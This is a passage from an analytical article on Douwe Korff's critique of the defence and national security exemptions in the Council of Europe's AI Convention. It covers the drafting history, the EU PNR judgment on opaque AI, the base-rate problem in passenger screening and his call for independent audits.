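# Douwe Korff's critique of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

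## Korff, the Convention and what he wrote about it

Douwe Korff is a Dutch human rights lawyer and an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University. In October 2022 he completed *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (the Opinion), a legal critique of two European laws on artificial intelligence then in preparation: the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty at an early stage of drafting. The Council of Europe adopted the treaty in May 2024 as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Korff objected that governments wanted to leave AI in defence, national security and cross-border policing outside the new rules. In January 2024, near the end of the treaty talks, he also signed an open letter to the negotiators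 with many academics and civil-society groups. The letter is a joint text, so the source for Korff's own legal argument is the Opinion, which deals with the 2022 draft.

His main field besides human rights is data protection, the law on what states and companies may do with information about people. He studied at the Free University of Amsterdam and the European University Institute in Florence, and about:intel, a European discussion site on surveillance, also lists fellowships at Yale's Information Society Project and at the Centre for Internet and Human Rights of the European University Viadrina. He has written on state surveillance for the Council of Europe itself, in a 2014 paper on the rule of law on the internet for its Commissioner for Human Rights and a 2015 report on airline passenger records for the committee responsible for its data protection treaty. He has also done commercial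 work. According to Biometric Update's *Articles By Douwe Korff*, he was the leading European lawyer in setting up the European Privacy Seal, a certificate for products that comply with data protection law, and in 2018 he became data protection officer at ValidSoft, a company that sells voice recognition for identity checks. He therefore does not oppose biometric technology as such, which is useful context for his harsher passages.

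### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it, as do others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It is also separate from the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the EU governments vote on EU law. The founding states signed its Statute in London on 5 May 1949. According to the Council of Europe's summary of that treaty, the purpose is greater unity among the members, for the sake of their common ideals and their economic and social progress.

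The Council of Europe works mostly through treaties, which its members negotiate and each state then chooses whether to join. It cannot legislate like the EU, whose regulations, such as the AI Act, apply in every EU country whether or not that country's government voted for them. A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It signs to declare its intention, then ratifies, normally after a vote in the national parliament. Its obligations begin only once it has ratified and the treaty as a whole has come into force. According to the Council of Europe, its Treaty Office in Strasbourg organises the ceremonies and registers each ratification with any declarations attached to it.

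The best-known of these treaties is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). All 46 members are parties to it, and anyone who believes one of those states has violated their rights can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. The AI Convention created no such court. Its follow-up body is a Conference of the Parties, where, according to the Council of Europe, official representatives of the member governments determine how far those governments are carrying out the treaty. Korff's arguments about the AI treaty rely heavily on the ECHR, partly because the ECHR has judges and seventy years of case law.

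States outside Europe can join the AI Convention too. Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States and the Holy See, all observers at the Council of Europe, took part in the negotiations, as did the EU, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Countries that had no part in the drafting may accede later. The Council of Europe had already opened its Budapest Convention on cybercrime to non-European states, and the United States and Japan have both joined it. There was a clear case for doing the same with AI, since many of the companies that build the most widely used systems are American. But this meant the text had to suit governments that have never accepted the ECHR or its court, some of which have large armed forces and intelligence services.

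### From the zero draft to December 2026

Preparatory work began in 2019, when the Council of Europe asked an ad hoc committee to study whether a binding treaty on AI was feasible. In 2022 the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over, and states negotiated the text there. A first version, the "zero draft", circulated among the negotiators that year. It was confidential, but Korff saw it and noted that its name meant it was a tentative attempt and not yet a formal draft. His Opinion followed in October. Its criticisms of the treaty therefore apply to wording that the public could not read at the time and that the negotiators later changed.

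In May 2023 the member countries' heads of state and government met in Reykjavík and promised to finish the treaty as a priority. The Committee of Ministers, in which the 46 governments take the organisation's decisions, adopted it on 17 May 2024. The Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention* listed ten signatories that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU.

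More than two years later, the treaty has many more signatures than ratifications. By the Council of Europe's (2026) count, Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, about a third of its membership. The other six are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. EU countries are not listed individually because the EU signed as a bloc.

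The EU is also the only signatory that has ratified. The European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty on 3 June 2025, in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). EU governments gave their approval on 21 April, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, Moldova, during a session of the Committee of Ministers, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

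As of early December 2026, the Convention binds no one, because one ratification is not enough to bring it into force. According to the Council of Europe's September 2024 announcement, carried by Irish Tech News as *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. There is also a waiting period of at least three months, so even if four more ratifications came in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force in April 2027 at the earliest.

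The EU's ratification also has a limit that bears directly on Korff's subject. In a declaration reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU applied the treaty to its territory "with regard to the competence of the Union". National security lies largely outside that competence because the EU's founding treaty leaves it to the member countries. The only party to have ratified so far therefore has little say over armies and intelligence services.

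### The Opinion

Korff wrote the Opinion for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an organisation in The Hague that works on the law affecting civil society. ECNL was already campaigning on the subject and had published a briefing with proposed amendments to the AI Act. It presented the Opinion as help for the people drafting the AI Act and the Convention. The Opinion is therefore advocacy by a specialist. That is no reason to discount its legal reasoning, but it is unlikely to spend long on the best opposing arguments.

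ECNL also put the thesis most sharply, warning that if the attempts to exclude national security, defence and transnational law enforcement succeeded, they would turn the whole "military-industrial-political complex" into "a largely digital rights-free zone". The word "largely" matters, because an exemption in the AI Convention removes only the duties under that Convention. A European army or secret service would still be bound by the ECHR, as Korff knows, since he argues from the ECHR throughout. He fears that a new treaty from the same organisation, if it exempted military uses, would imply a retreat from protections that the older treaties already provide. The phrase exaggerates the effect in Europe, but it is closer to the truth for a state such as the United States, which is not a party to the ECHR. An exemption there would leave security uses of AI to domestic law and to whatever other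 treaties the state has joined.

The Opinion reaches 14 numbered conclusions, most of them about the EU. The AI Act, still a bill in 2022, sorted AI systems by risk, banned a few uses as "unacceptable" and put strict conditions on others that it classed as "high-risk". Korff started from a ruling by the EU's highest court on 21 June 2022 about the screening of airline passenger records (the PNR judgment). He read it as establishing that opaque AI systems are incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights because they destroy the right to an effective remedy. He calls such systems "unchallengeable" because nobody can explain their output, which leaves the people affected unable to contest the decision. He therefore concluded (Conclusion 4) that the AI Act must ban every unexplainable system used for decisions that significantly affect a person's rights.

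In several of the conclusions that follow, Korff tried to close ways around that ban. EU countries keep control of their own national security, but he argued in Conclusion 5 that the Charter still applies when a country, for security reasons, places obligations on bodies that EU law regulates, for example by ordering a telephone company to hand over data. In Conclusion 6 he asked for rules that stop Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, from escaping the AI Act by exchanging data with national security services. In Conclusion 8 he found no justification for the Act's military exemption. He wanted a ban on placing unexplainable military systems on the EU market, and for other military AI the same conditions as for high-risk civilian products: an assessment before sale, risk management, technical records open to inspection, and monitoring afterwards. In Conclusion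 9 he extended the ban on unexplainable systems to the EU's foreign and defence policy, above all to decisions on the use of force.

Korff turns to the Convention near the end. In Conclusion 12, he urges the negotiators to delete the zero draft's exemption for national defence. Conclusion 13 extends the prohibition in Conclusion 4 to the Council of Europe. Article 13 of the ECHR also guarantees a right to an effective remedy, and Korff expected the Strasbourg court to interpret it as the EU court had interpreted the equivalent right in the Charter, though the EU court's rulings do not bind it. If it did, unchallengeable systems would violate the ECHR as well, and the AI treaty could never allow them for decisions about people.

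Conclusion 14, the most practical of the set, applies to both laws. It recommends that independent experts continuously test and audit AI systems against peer-reviewed standards, checking for plain errors, bias against particular groups and excessive rates of false alarms or missed cases. Outside scientists should then be able to review the results, the data and the algorithms, including on behalf of the people affected, and neither commercial confidentiality nor national security should be grounds for withholding them. Few intelligence services would show outside reviewers how a targeting or watchlist system works, and the executive summary of the Opinion proposes no compromise, such as review by judges or inspectors with security clearance.

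### Exemptions and exceptions

Much of the dispute over the Convention concerns two kinds of clause that look alike, exemptions and exceptions. An exemption puts an activity wholly outside a treaty, while an exception keeps it inside but allows the state to limit people's rights, provided that each limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two terms. ECNL, for example, objected to a "blanket" exemption for national security, arguing that any exemption must be proportionate, but only an exception, as defined here, can meet that requirement.

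Suppose police install cameras at a railway station, with software that compares every passing face with a list of wanted people. The software wrongly matches a woman on her way to work to someone on the list, and officers detain her for six hours before discovering the mistake.

A treaty with an exemption for policing would not cover her case. The system's purpose alone would exclude the case, so nobody would consider under the treaty how accurate the software was or whether a crowded station was a sensible place for it. Although governments wrote the treaty specifically for AI, it would not require the state to give her an explanation or a way to complain. She may still have rights under national law or the ECHR.

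An exception would still let the police refuse to tell people in advance that they are on the list, since a warning would help a suspect flee. But the police would have to name the law that permits this secrecy, show that the investigation needs it, and limit its scope and duration to that need. Once the officers know they have the wrong woman, they have little reason to keep information from her, and a refusal to explain what happened would be hard to defend. The state must justify its use of the exception, and a court or supervisory body can review that justification.

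An exemption for national security also gives a ministry a strong incentive to describe a border-control or protest-monitoring system in those terms. The label takes the system out of the treaty altogether, and the treaty gives nobody the authority to question the label. If national security were only an exception, the system would stay under the treaty and the label could be challenged.

According to Korff, the zero draft contained an exemption for national defence and a separate exception clause. He wanted the exemption removed. He could accept an exception clause in principle, provided it never covered systems that cannot be challenged. In his view, if the police cannot find out why the software selected someone, no degree of necessity makes its use against that person lawful.

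## Defence and national security

Korff wanted to remove a one-sentence exemption for national defence. Article 4(2) of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), a restricted paper of 30 June that later leaked, excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense" from the treaty. The CAI's secretariat argued that the treaty had to exclude defence because Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute puts it outside the organisation's mandate. Korff disputes this reasoning in section 4.2 of the Opinion, mostly by looking at what the organisation had done in its other treaties.

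### The argument from the Statute

Korff first assumes that the secretariat's reading of Article 1(d) is correct. The article does not single out AI, so if it bars the Council of Europe from writing treaty rules that apply to the armed forces, it must have barred such rules in every treaty since 1949, including the ECHR.

The ECHR applies to the armed forces. Its Article 15 lets governments suspend some of their obligations in wartime, which would be unnecessary if those obligations did not apply in war. Korff also cites the Strasbourg court's rulings on killings by soldiers in Northern Ireland, Chechnya and the Kurdish region of Turkey.

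Korff examined how 25 Council of Europe treaties deal with the military. Only one excludes military activity, and its explanatory report does not cite Article 1(d), so the drafters presumably had another reason. He points out that some of the treaties explicitly apply to military matters or armed conflict.

The secretariat therefore faces a dilemma. If Article 1(d) does not require the exemption, the legal reason for it disappears. If it does, states that accept the exemption concede that European human rights law should never have covered their armies. Korff calls this second outcome "a fundamental retreat" and the exemption itself "reprehensible".

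This answer to the secretariat is hard to fault. The Council of Europe cannot disregard a rule in its most important treaty for seventy years and then claim that the rule limits what it can do on AI. The history also suggests a narrower meaning for Article 1(d). Governments signed the Statute a month after the North Atlantic Treaty, and two of the ten founding members, Ireland and Sweden, stayed out of that alliance. The clause makes sense as an assurance to them that the new organisation would not make defence policy, which is much narrower than a ban on human rights rules for soldiers.

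Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it appears. Most treaties that do not mention the military are about something else, so the omission is little evidence of how the drafters understood the Statute. The three groups of killings all happened in operations that states ran on territory they claimed as their own, which a government could describe as internal security. The court has been inconsistent about wars between states. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, in January 2021, it held that the ECHR did not protect people from attack during the five days of active fighting in 2008, and it moved away from that position only in July 2025, in a case about Ukraine. Korff therefore overstated a good point when he wrote in 2022 that the ECHR had until then "fully applied" to military activities.

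### Leaving defence out of one treaty

States can avoid this dilemma, however. By Korff's own account, his warning about a retreat applies only if states accept that the exemption is *necessary* to comply with the Statute. A government can reject that view and still leave defence out of the AI treaty simply because it prefers to, without conceding anything about the ECHR, which is a separate agreement with its own court.

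The secretariat maintained that the exemption would not weaken existing protection, and the text supports this. Article 9 of the zero draft provided that nothing in the new treaty could limit rights people already had under national law or another agreement, and Article 21 of the adopted Convention gives the same guarantee. Article 21 would be enough to defeat a defence ministry's argument before the European Court of Human Rights that the Convention had released it from the ECHR.

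The remaining part of Korff's worry is political. Once states have excluded defence from one human rights treaty, using the Statute's wording, they may find it easier to ask for the same exclusion in the next. That could well happen, but a survey of older treaties cannot prove a prediction about what governments will do.

According to the official Explanatory Report issued with the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters "decided to use language taken from" Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute for the defence clause. They add that international law still covers AI in national defence. They do not claim that the Statute required the clause, so their legal position is close to Korff's, although they kept the clause he wanted removed. They also give no practical reason for it, such as military secrecy or the speed of combat.

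There was a better defence of the exemption, at least for AI used on the battlefield. States already discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, and the law of armed conflict has detailed rules on whom soldiers may attack. A government could reasonably say that a human rights body with no military expertise should not add a second set of rules. This argument is much weaker for the many military uses of AI that have little to do with the battlefield, such as screening recruits or watching the perimeter of a base.

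According to the drafters, the Convention creates no new human rights and is meant to help states carry out their existing obligations. If so, extending it to the armed forces would have burdened governments less than their resistance suggests, since the added duties would have been mostly procedural. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), which went to parliamentarians in March of that year, requires states to document systems that could seriously affect human rights, assess their risks, test them before first use where appropriate, and give people a way to complain, but the armed forces are exempt from these duties.

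### How national security left the treaty

The drafts treated national security differently from defence, and for most of the drafting process they did not exempt it. Article 8 of the zero draft contained a narrow exception, which let states restrict the rights in Article 7 for the sake of national security where this was "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". Those rights included the right to learn that an AI system had played a part in a decision, to get an explanation where appropriate, and to have a human review the decision. The exception did not cover the risk assessments in Article 11, so an intelligence service could have kept its methods from the people it watched but would still have had to assess how those methods might affect them.

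The Opinion contains no argument against a national security exemption in the Convention, because there was no such exemption in 2022. Korff's main arguments on national security concern EU law.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), which appeared in January, changed little. It kept the defence exemption. Its exception clause no longer named national security but referred to any "legitimate public interest", which includes national security.

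Shortly before the next draft was released, civil-society groups asked that the treaty exempt neither national defence nor national security, in a statement published by the Swiss digital rights organisation Digitale Gesellschaft (2023). The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dated 7 July, surprisingly exempted neither. Its article on scope excluded only some research. Defence and national security appeared instead in a list of permitted grounds for restrictions at the start of the chapter on principles, alongside others such as public health and the prevention of crime.

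On paper, the July text gave Korff what he had argued for. It is also the best evidence for his reading of Article 1(d), better than anything in the Opinion. The CAI's chair had prepared it with the help of the secretariat, which had cited the Statute as the reason for the exemption. The secretariat could not have helped to draft treaty provisions on defence if the Statute ruled them out.

This gain was fragile, though. The committee had not yet discussed these clauses, and the exception allowed any restrictions that a state's domestic law and international obligations already permitted, with no separate test of necessity. In a country with permissive surveillance laws and few treaty commitments, the clauses would have changed little for the intelligence services.

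By August the exclusions were still, or again, under discussion. In *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023), ECNL and Stop Killer Robots warned that negotiators in both Brussels and Strasbourg were considering them, and that the result would be a "huge regulatory gap".

### The Conference of INGOs

In September 2023 the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, took a formal position in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*. The document is just over a page long and makes a stronger case than Korff's dilemma does.

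CINGO argued that the ECHR already treats national security as an exception. National authorities have some latitude in judging whether a restriction is justified, but the Strasbourg court has held since *Handyside v. United Kingdom* in 1976 that this latitude has limits. The UN's human rights covenants take a similar approach. A blanket exemption in the AI treaty would therefore depart from the approach states had used everywhere else.

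CINGO also anticipated the reply that the ECHR would still apply as general law, whatever the AI treaty exempted. That reply fails for the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Israel, which CINGO expected to ratify the treaty, because the ECHR does not bind them. The ECHR's tests would apply to those countries only if the new treaty included them. The savings clause is a good answer to Korff's concern that Europeans might lose protection, but it does not address CINGO's concern that people outside Europe would never gain it, because the clause only preserves protection that already exists.

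Korff's critique proposed that negotiators either leave national security out of the text, so that national courts would weigh it against rights in each case, or mention it only as a ground for restrictions that meet the usual tests. The second option is clearly better, because leaving it out would work tolerably where judges are willing to question the security services but badly where they defer to them.

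The paper does not cite Korff, though his Opinion must have been known, since ECNL, which commissioned it, represents CINGO in the CAI. Seven other observers in the negotiations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, endorsed the position.

### Four options and a final text

States were still divided in December, when the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) set out four competing clauses on national security. Options A and A2 were exemptions, on condition that the state's conduct complied with international law. Option B protected any measures a state "determines are necessary" for its security, which would have let each government decide for itself what was necessary, subject to its international obligations. Option C, which was close to what CINGO wanted, let a state restrict the application of the treaty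 where an activity was necessary to protect essential security interests. On defence, the draft dropped the July approach and offered only a plain exemption.

Article 3(2) of the March 2024 text, which ministers adopted in May, keeps Option A in a looser form. Option A covered activities "to protect essential national security interests", while Article 3(2) covers activities "related to the protection of" a state's national security interests. The word "essential" is gone, and an activity now needs only to be related to protecting security, where before it had to serve that purpose. The proviso that the state acts in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions is now introduced by "with the understanding that" instead of "if".

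That last change could matter considerably. Under "if", an intelligence service that broke human rights law with an AI system would lose the exemption, and the Convention's duties would apply to the system. An "understanding" may be only a shared expectation. The drafters wrote in the Explanatory Report that such activities "must" comply with international law, which favours the stricter reading, but the report is by its own terms not an authoritative interpretation.

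Even on the stricter reading, the proviso refers only to international law that already applies to the state. For a European government, that means the ECHR, which a court enforces. The United States has ratified the UN's covenant on civil and political rights but has long maintained that the covenant does not apply to its actions abroad, where most foreign intelligence work takes place.

Article 3(4) takes national defence out of the treaty altogether. The article attaches no proviso, and only the Explanatory Report adds that international law still applies. Article 3(4) also differs from Article 3(2), under which a government need not apply the Convention to its intelligence service but may choose to. Governments have no such choice for defence, although a parliament could pass equivalent rules for the army as national law. A military intelligence agency can plausibly claim either exemption.

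The adopted text is further from Korff's demands than the draft he criticised. It keeps the defence exemption he wanted deleted and adds one for national security, which in 2022 had been subject to a test of necessity.

### Parliamentarians and scholars

The last serious attempt to change these clauses came from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians that gives opinions on draft treaties. In April, Ævarsdóttir (2024) presented two amendments for the Assembly's legal affairs committee in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*. One would have replaced Article 3(2) with a clause letting a state restrict the Convention's application where an activity was "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests". The other would have deleted Article 3(4).

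The committee had in effect revived Option C and extended it to defence. It did not go as far as Korff, since the new clause made no special rule for unchallengeable systems. But its members, like the chair and secretariat in July 2023, evidently did not think the Statute prevented a Council of Europe treaty from covering defence. The draft opinion does not mention Korff or discuss Article 1(d). A month later the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention with both clauses unchanged.

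Outside commentators have tended more to explain the result than to criticise it. Before the treaty was adopted, the Global Governance Institute, a think tank, stressed in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* that the text was a consensus and that the negotiating states appeared to have settled some of the most divisive questions, including defence and national security. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, likewise urges readers to understand the treaty through the setting in which states negotiated it, and traces its scope, above all the split between public authorities and private companies, to that setting.

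This account of how the clauses came about is probably right, but it does not make them good clauses. A consensus text tends to settle near what the most reluctant participant will accept, and on national security the reluctant participants were governments with a direct interest in the outcome.

### One tool, two customers

Software with both police and intelligence uses illustrates the practical effect. Suppose the Convention has entered into force and a Council of Europe member state has ratified it. A city police force in that country buys a program that combines phone location records with street-camera images to work out who has been meeting whom. The police use it to investigate burglaries, and the country's intelligence service buys the same program to look for foreign agents.

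According to the Explanatory Report, the treaty covers ordinary law enforcement as long as national security is not at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security. The state must therefore ensure that someone assesses the risks of an AI system used by police and documents its use, and that anyone the system wrongly connects to a crime can complain to an authority. Article 3(3) exempts research on systems not yet available for use, but once a system is on offer, the drafters expected its design and development to comply as well, at least in principle, even if that work was done before anyone bought the system.

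An intelligence service that uses an AI program for surveillance can stay outside the Framework Convention. A company's engineers can too if they run the program for the service under contract, because the national security exemption applies whatever type of body does the work. The ECHR still requires a legal basis and a proportionate reason for the surveillance, but the Framework Convention does not oblige anyone to check how often the program makes false connections.

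Problems arise when the service and the police share results. For example, the service's copy might link a woman who organises protests outside an embassy to a suspected agent because their phones were often in the same café. The service passes her name to the police, who stop and search her. The Convention covers the search because it is police work, unless the police invoke national security themselves, but it exempts the activity that produced the link. She can ask the police why they chose her, but they have only a name from another agency.

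The exception clause in the zero draft would have required the service to justify withholding its reasons from her, and she could have disputed that justification. Under Article 3(2), the Convention does not require the service to give her reasons, and her best remaining argument is that the surveillance had nothing to do with national security. The negotiators' rejection of Option B helps her a little, since it suggests that the government's claim of national security can be challenged. But because the Convention has no court of its own, she would have to argue this before a national court, or eventually in Strasbourg under the ECHR, without the records that would show how the program connected her to the agent.

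## The right to a remedy against decisions that cannot be explained

Korff wanted the Convention to drop the defence exemption and to ban unchallengeable systems in every activity it covers, including ordinary police work. He bases his case on Conclusion 1 of the Opinion, according to which the PNR judgment held that such systems violate the very essence of the right to an effective remedy, and on his expectation that the Strasbourg court will agree.

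Article 52 of the EU Charter allows governments to limit most Charter rights proportionately, but they must always respect the essence of each right. No reason can justify breaching that essence, so a police force could not defend an unexplainable system by showing that it catches terrorists.

### What the EU court decided

The PNR case concerned a 2016 directive under which airlines send booking records to a police unit in each EU country. Software compares the records with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", profiles such as a last-minute cash booking on a route that drug smugglers use. An official must check each match by hand before the police act on it. The EU court upheld the directive but interpreted it so narrowly that a Verfassungsblog comment (2022), which Korff relied on, called the surviving law "a strange beast altered beyond recognition".

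The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria that software rewrites by itself do not qualify. In paragraph 194, the court therefore rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". In paragraph 195, the court adds that because AI is opaque, it "might be impossible" to find out why a program picked someone, and that using AI "may deprive" passengers of an effective judicial remedy. The court does not mention the essence of the right to a remedy in that paragraph.

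Self-modification and opacity are also different properties. Suppose a police unit trains a large neural network and then freezes it so that it no longer changes, yet nobody can say why it flagged a particular passenger. A simple points table whose weights the software updates every night would be easy to explain on any given day. The judgment plainly forbids the points table if no human reviews the updates. Korff's ban targets the neural network, which the judgment covers only through its cautious sentences about opacity.

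Other lawyers read the passage more cautiously than Korff. Janneke Gerards calls paragraph 194 "rather ambiguous" in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023) and thinks it allows machine learning under very strict conditions. Another Verfassungsblog comment (2023), published the same day, calls the exact scope of the prohibition "debatable" but is clear that the court requires meaningful human intervention. In *Did the PNR judgment address the core issues raised by mass surveillance?*, Korff (2024) repeated that black-box systems violate the very essence of the right. He concluded in the abstract that EU countries still using them for passenger screening are breaking the law. That claim is much easier to defend than a ban on every such system used for significant decisions.

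A few paragraphs later, the same judgment offers a better argument for Korff's position. Gerards lists the procedural duties in that passage: the police must document the processing, the people affected must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, and a court must be able to check both. The judges allowed the state to withhold the details from a passenger where national security is at risk, but not from the court. Police who use a program that nobody understands cannot meet these duties, because they have nothing useful to show the court. The duties come from the judges' interpretation of one directive, so they do not bind tax offices or welfare agencies, but they are stated more firmly than the tentative point in paragraph 195.

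Gerards also sees a problem with any ban. If officials replace the algorithm with profiles based on their own experience, those profiles may be just as prejudiced, and it is far from clear that they would be more transparent or produce fewer errors. A border guard can always give a reason for stopping someone, but it may not be the real reason.

### How much explanation is enough

The EU court has since ruled twice on automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, it held that a German credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the rules just by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. According to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq, the person involved must actually reflect on the decision.

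C-203/22, decided in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile operator that refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of a poor result in an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. If the credit agency claims that the material contains trade secrets, it must show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

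Both rulings support Korff in one respect, since a company that cannot explain an automated decision now breaks the law. But they require less of an explanation than he does. The agency can rerun a neural network with a higher income and report whether the result changes, without anyone understanding how the network reached it. Many systems that Korff would call unexplainable could probably meet this standard. He concedes in the Opinion that explainable learning systems may be developed, so his ban was never meant to cover all machine learning. The ban would still have needed a definition of "explainable", and the ruling in the Austrian customer's case suggests that courts may accept less than he wanted.

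That answer might be of little use to someone the police have stopped. A traveller who learns that paying by card would have avoided the alarm has a reason to challenge. But if the alarm depended on forty small details of the booking, changing any one of them may make no difference, and the traveller learns almost nothing. The GDPR also does not apply to police work. A separate EU directive covers the police, and its right of access, unlike the GDPR's, does not expressly include the logic of an automated decision.

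### Whether Strasbourg will follow

Korff's prediction about the ECHR is less certain than his reading of EU law. Article 47 of the Charter guarantees a remedy before a court or tribunal, while Article 13 of the ECHR requires only a remedy before a "national authority", which need not be a court. The Strasbourg court also does not treat Article 13 as an absolute rule. In *Klass v. Germany*, a 1978 case on phone tapping, it held that the remedy need only be "as effective as can be" given the limits that secret surveillance imposes.

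The *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2024), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, lists no case whose outcome depended on whether anyone could explain an AI system's output. It covers free expression, fair trials and discrimination but has no chapter on Article 13, and it expressly avoids predicting how the judges will decide future AI cases.

Some of the fair-trial rulings it describes support Korff's argument. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), a conviction for membership of a terrorist organisation rested decisively on data showing that the defendant had used an encrypted messaging app. The defendant never had full access to the data, and the national courts did not answer vital questions about it. The Strasbourg court found the trial unfair and warned that judges may struggle to establish whether untested electronic evidence is accurate. It would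 be odd for the same court to accept a conviction based on an algorithm's output that no expert could test.

*Sigurður Einarsson v. Iceland* (2019) is less encouraging. Prosecutors had used search software to sift a huge volume of data about a collapsed bank. The court said that the defence should have had a chance to help set the search criteria, but found that the lack of access had not made the trial unfair overall. In both cases, the state held information that it had not shared, and a judge could have ordered it to disclose more, but such an order does not help when nobody has the explanation.

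The European Court of Human Rights has preferred requiring safeguards for mass surveillance to banning it. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it ruled against Britain's bulk interception of communications because the safeguards were inadequate, but accepted that states may in principle run such systems. The court could well treat AI the same way, ruling against a particular use of an unexplainable system without declaring all such systems unlawful. Korff's demand that the Convention *never* allow them depends on the court making that broader ruling.

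### The base-rate problem

Korff's second objection to mass screening is statistical. Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are extremely rare, and ignoring that rarity is called the base-rate fallacy. As a hypothetical example, suppose 500 million people fly in a year, 5,000 of them are real targets, and the software classifies both targets and everyone else correctly 99.9% of the time.

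| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real targets | 4,995 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 499,995 | 499,495,005 | 499,995,000 |

The software misses only five targets but also flags about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a hundred is correct. When targets are this rare, the share of correct alarms is roughly the share of targets among travellers (0.001%) divided by the false alarm rate (0.1%), or 1%. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* reaches almost the same result with a million inhabitants, 100 terrorists and a test that is 99% accurate, because targets and errors are both ten times as common in that example.

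Before the judgment, Korff (2021) estimated that complex profiles wrongly label "tens, perhaps hundreds of thousands" of innocent travellers. The actual error rate was high but less extreme than in the example. According to the PNR judgment, officials found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated systems in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. Real targets were probably more common than one in 100,000, partly because the directive covers many serious crimes besides terrorism and partly because the software also looks for people already on wanted lists.

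In his 2024 article, Korff called the court's failure to address the base-rate fallacy "a lethal defect". That is somewhat harsh, since the judges did discuss false matches and relied on the manual check to catch them. In the example, that check would be feasible, since 500,000 alarms at ten minutes each would occupy about fifty full-time officials for a year. But false alarms are harder to correct when the program gives no reason for them, because an official may not be able to find out enough in ten minutes.

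But opacity does not cause these false positives. A fully transparent rule with the same accuracy would also flag 500,000 innocent people, each with a clear explanation. The base-rate problem is therefore a strong argument against searching whole populations for very rare offenders, but a weak one for banning unexplainable AI in other settings. If a tax office uses a neural network to find errors in returns, and one in five returns has an error, most of the network's alarms may be correct. Korff's argument about remedies would still apply to those taxpayers, but the base rate would no longer support it.

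### Independent audits

The statistics support Korff's demand in Conclusion 14 for continuous, independent audits. In 2021 he had proposed two tests for any mass surveillance measure: the authorities must show, with "hard, verifiable, peer-reviewable data", that it contributes significantly to its stated purpose and that it has not seriously harmed the rights and interests of the people it covers. He criticised the European Commission and the Dutch justice minister for calling passenger screening effective largely because the authorities that used it said so. He said in 2024 that neither the Commission nor the EU countries had tried to find out whether the screening discriminated.

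Auditors can answer some of these questions without explaining any individual output. They could count how many alarms officials later dismissed, compare the rate across nationalities, and check whether it changed after an update. They would have more trouble with missed targets, because there is no record of a smuggler whom both the software and the police missed. Even a good audit would not show a particular traveller why the software picked them out. Korff was right to ask for audits as well as explanations. But audits also give governments an argument against his ban, since regular testing can keep an opaque system under some control.

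### Remedies in the adopted treaty

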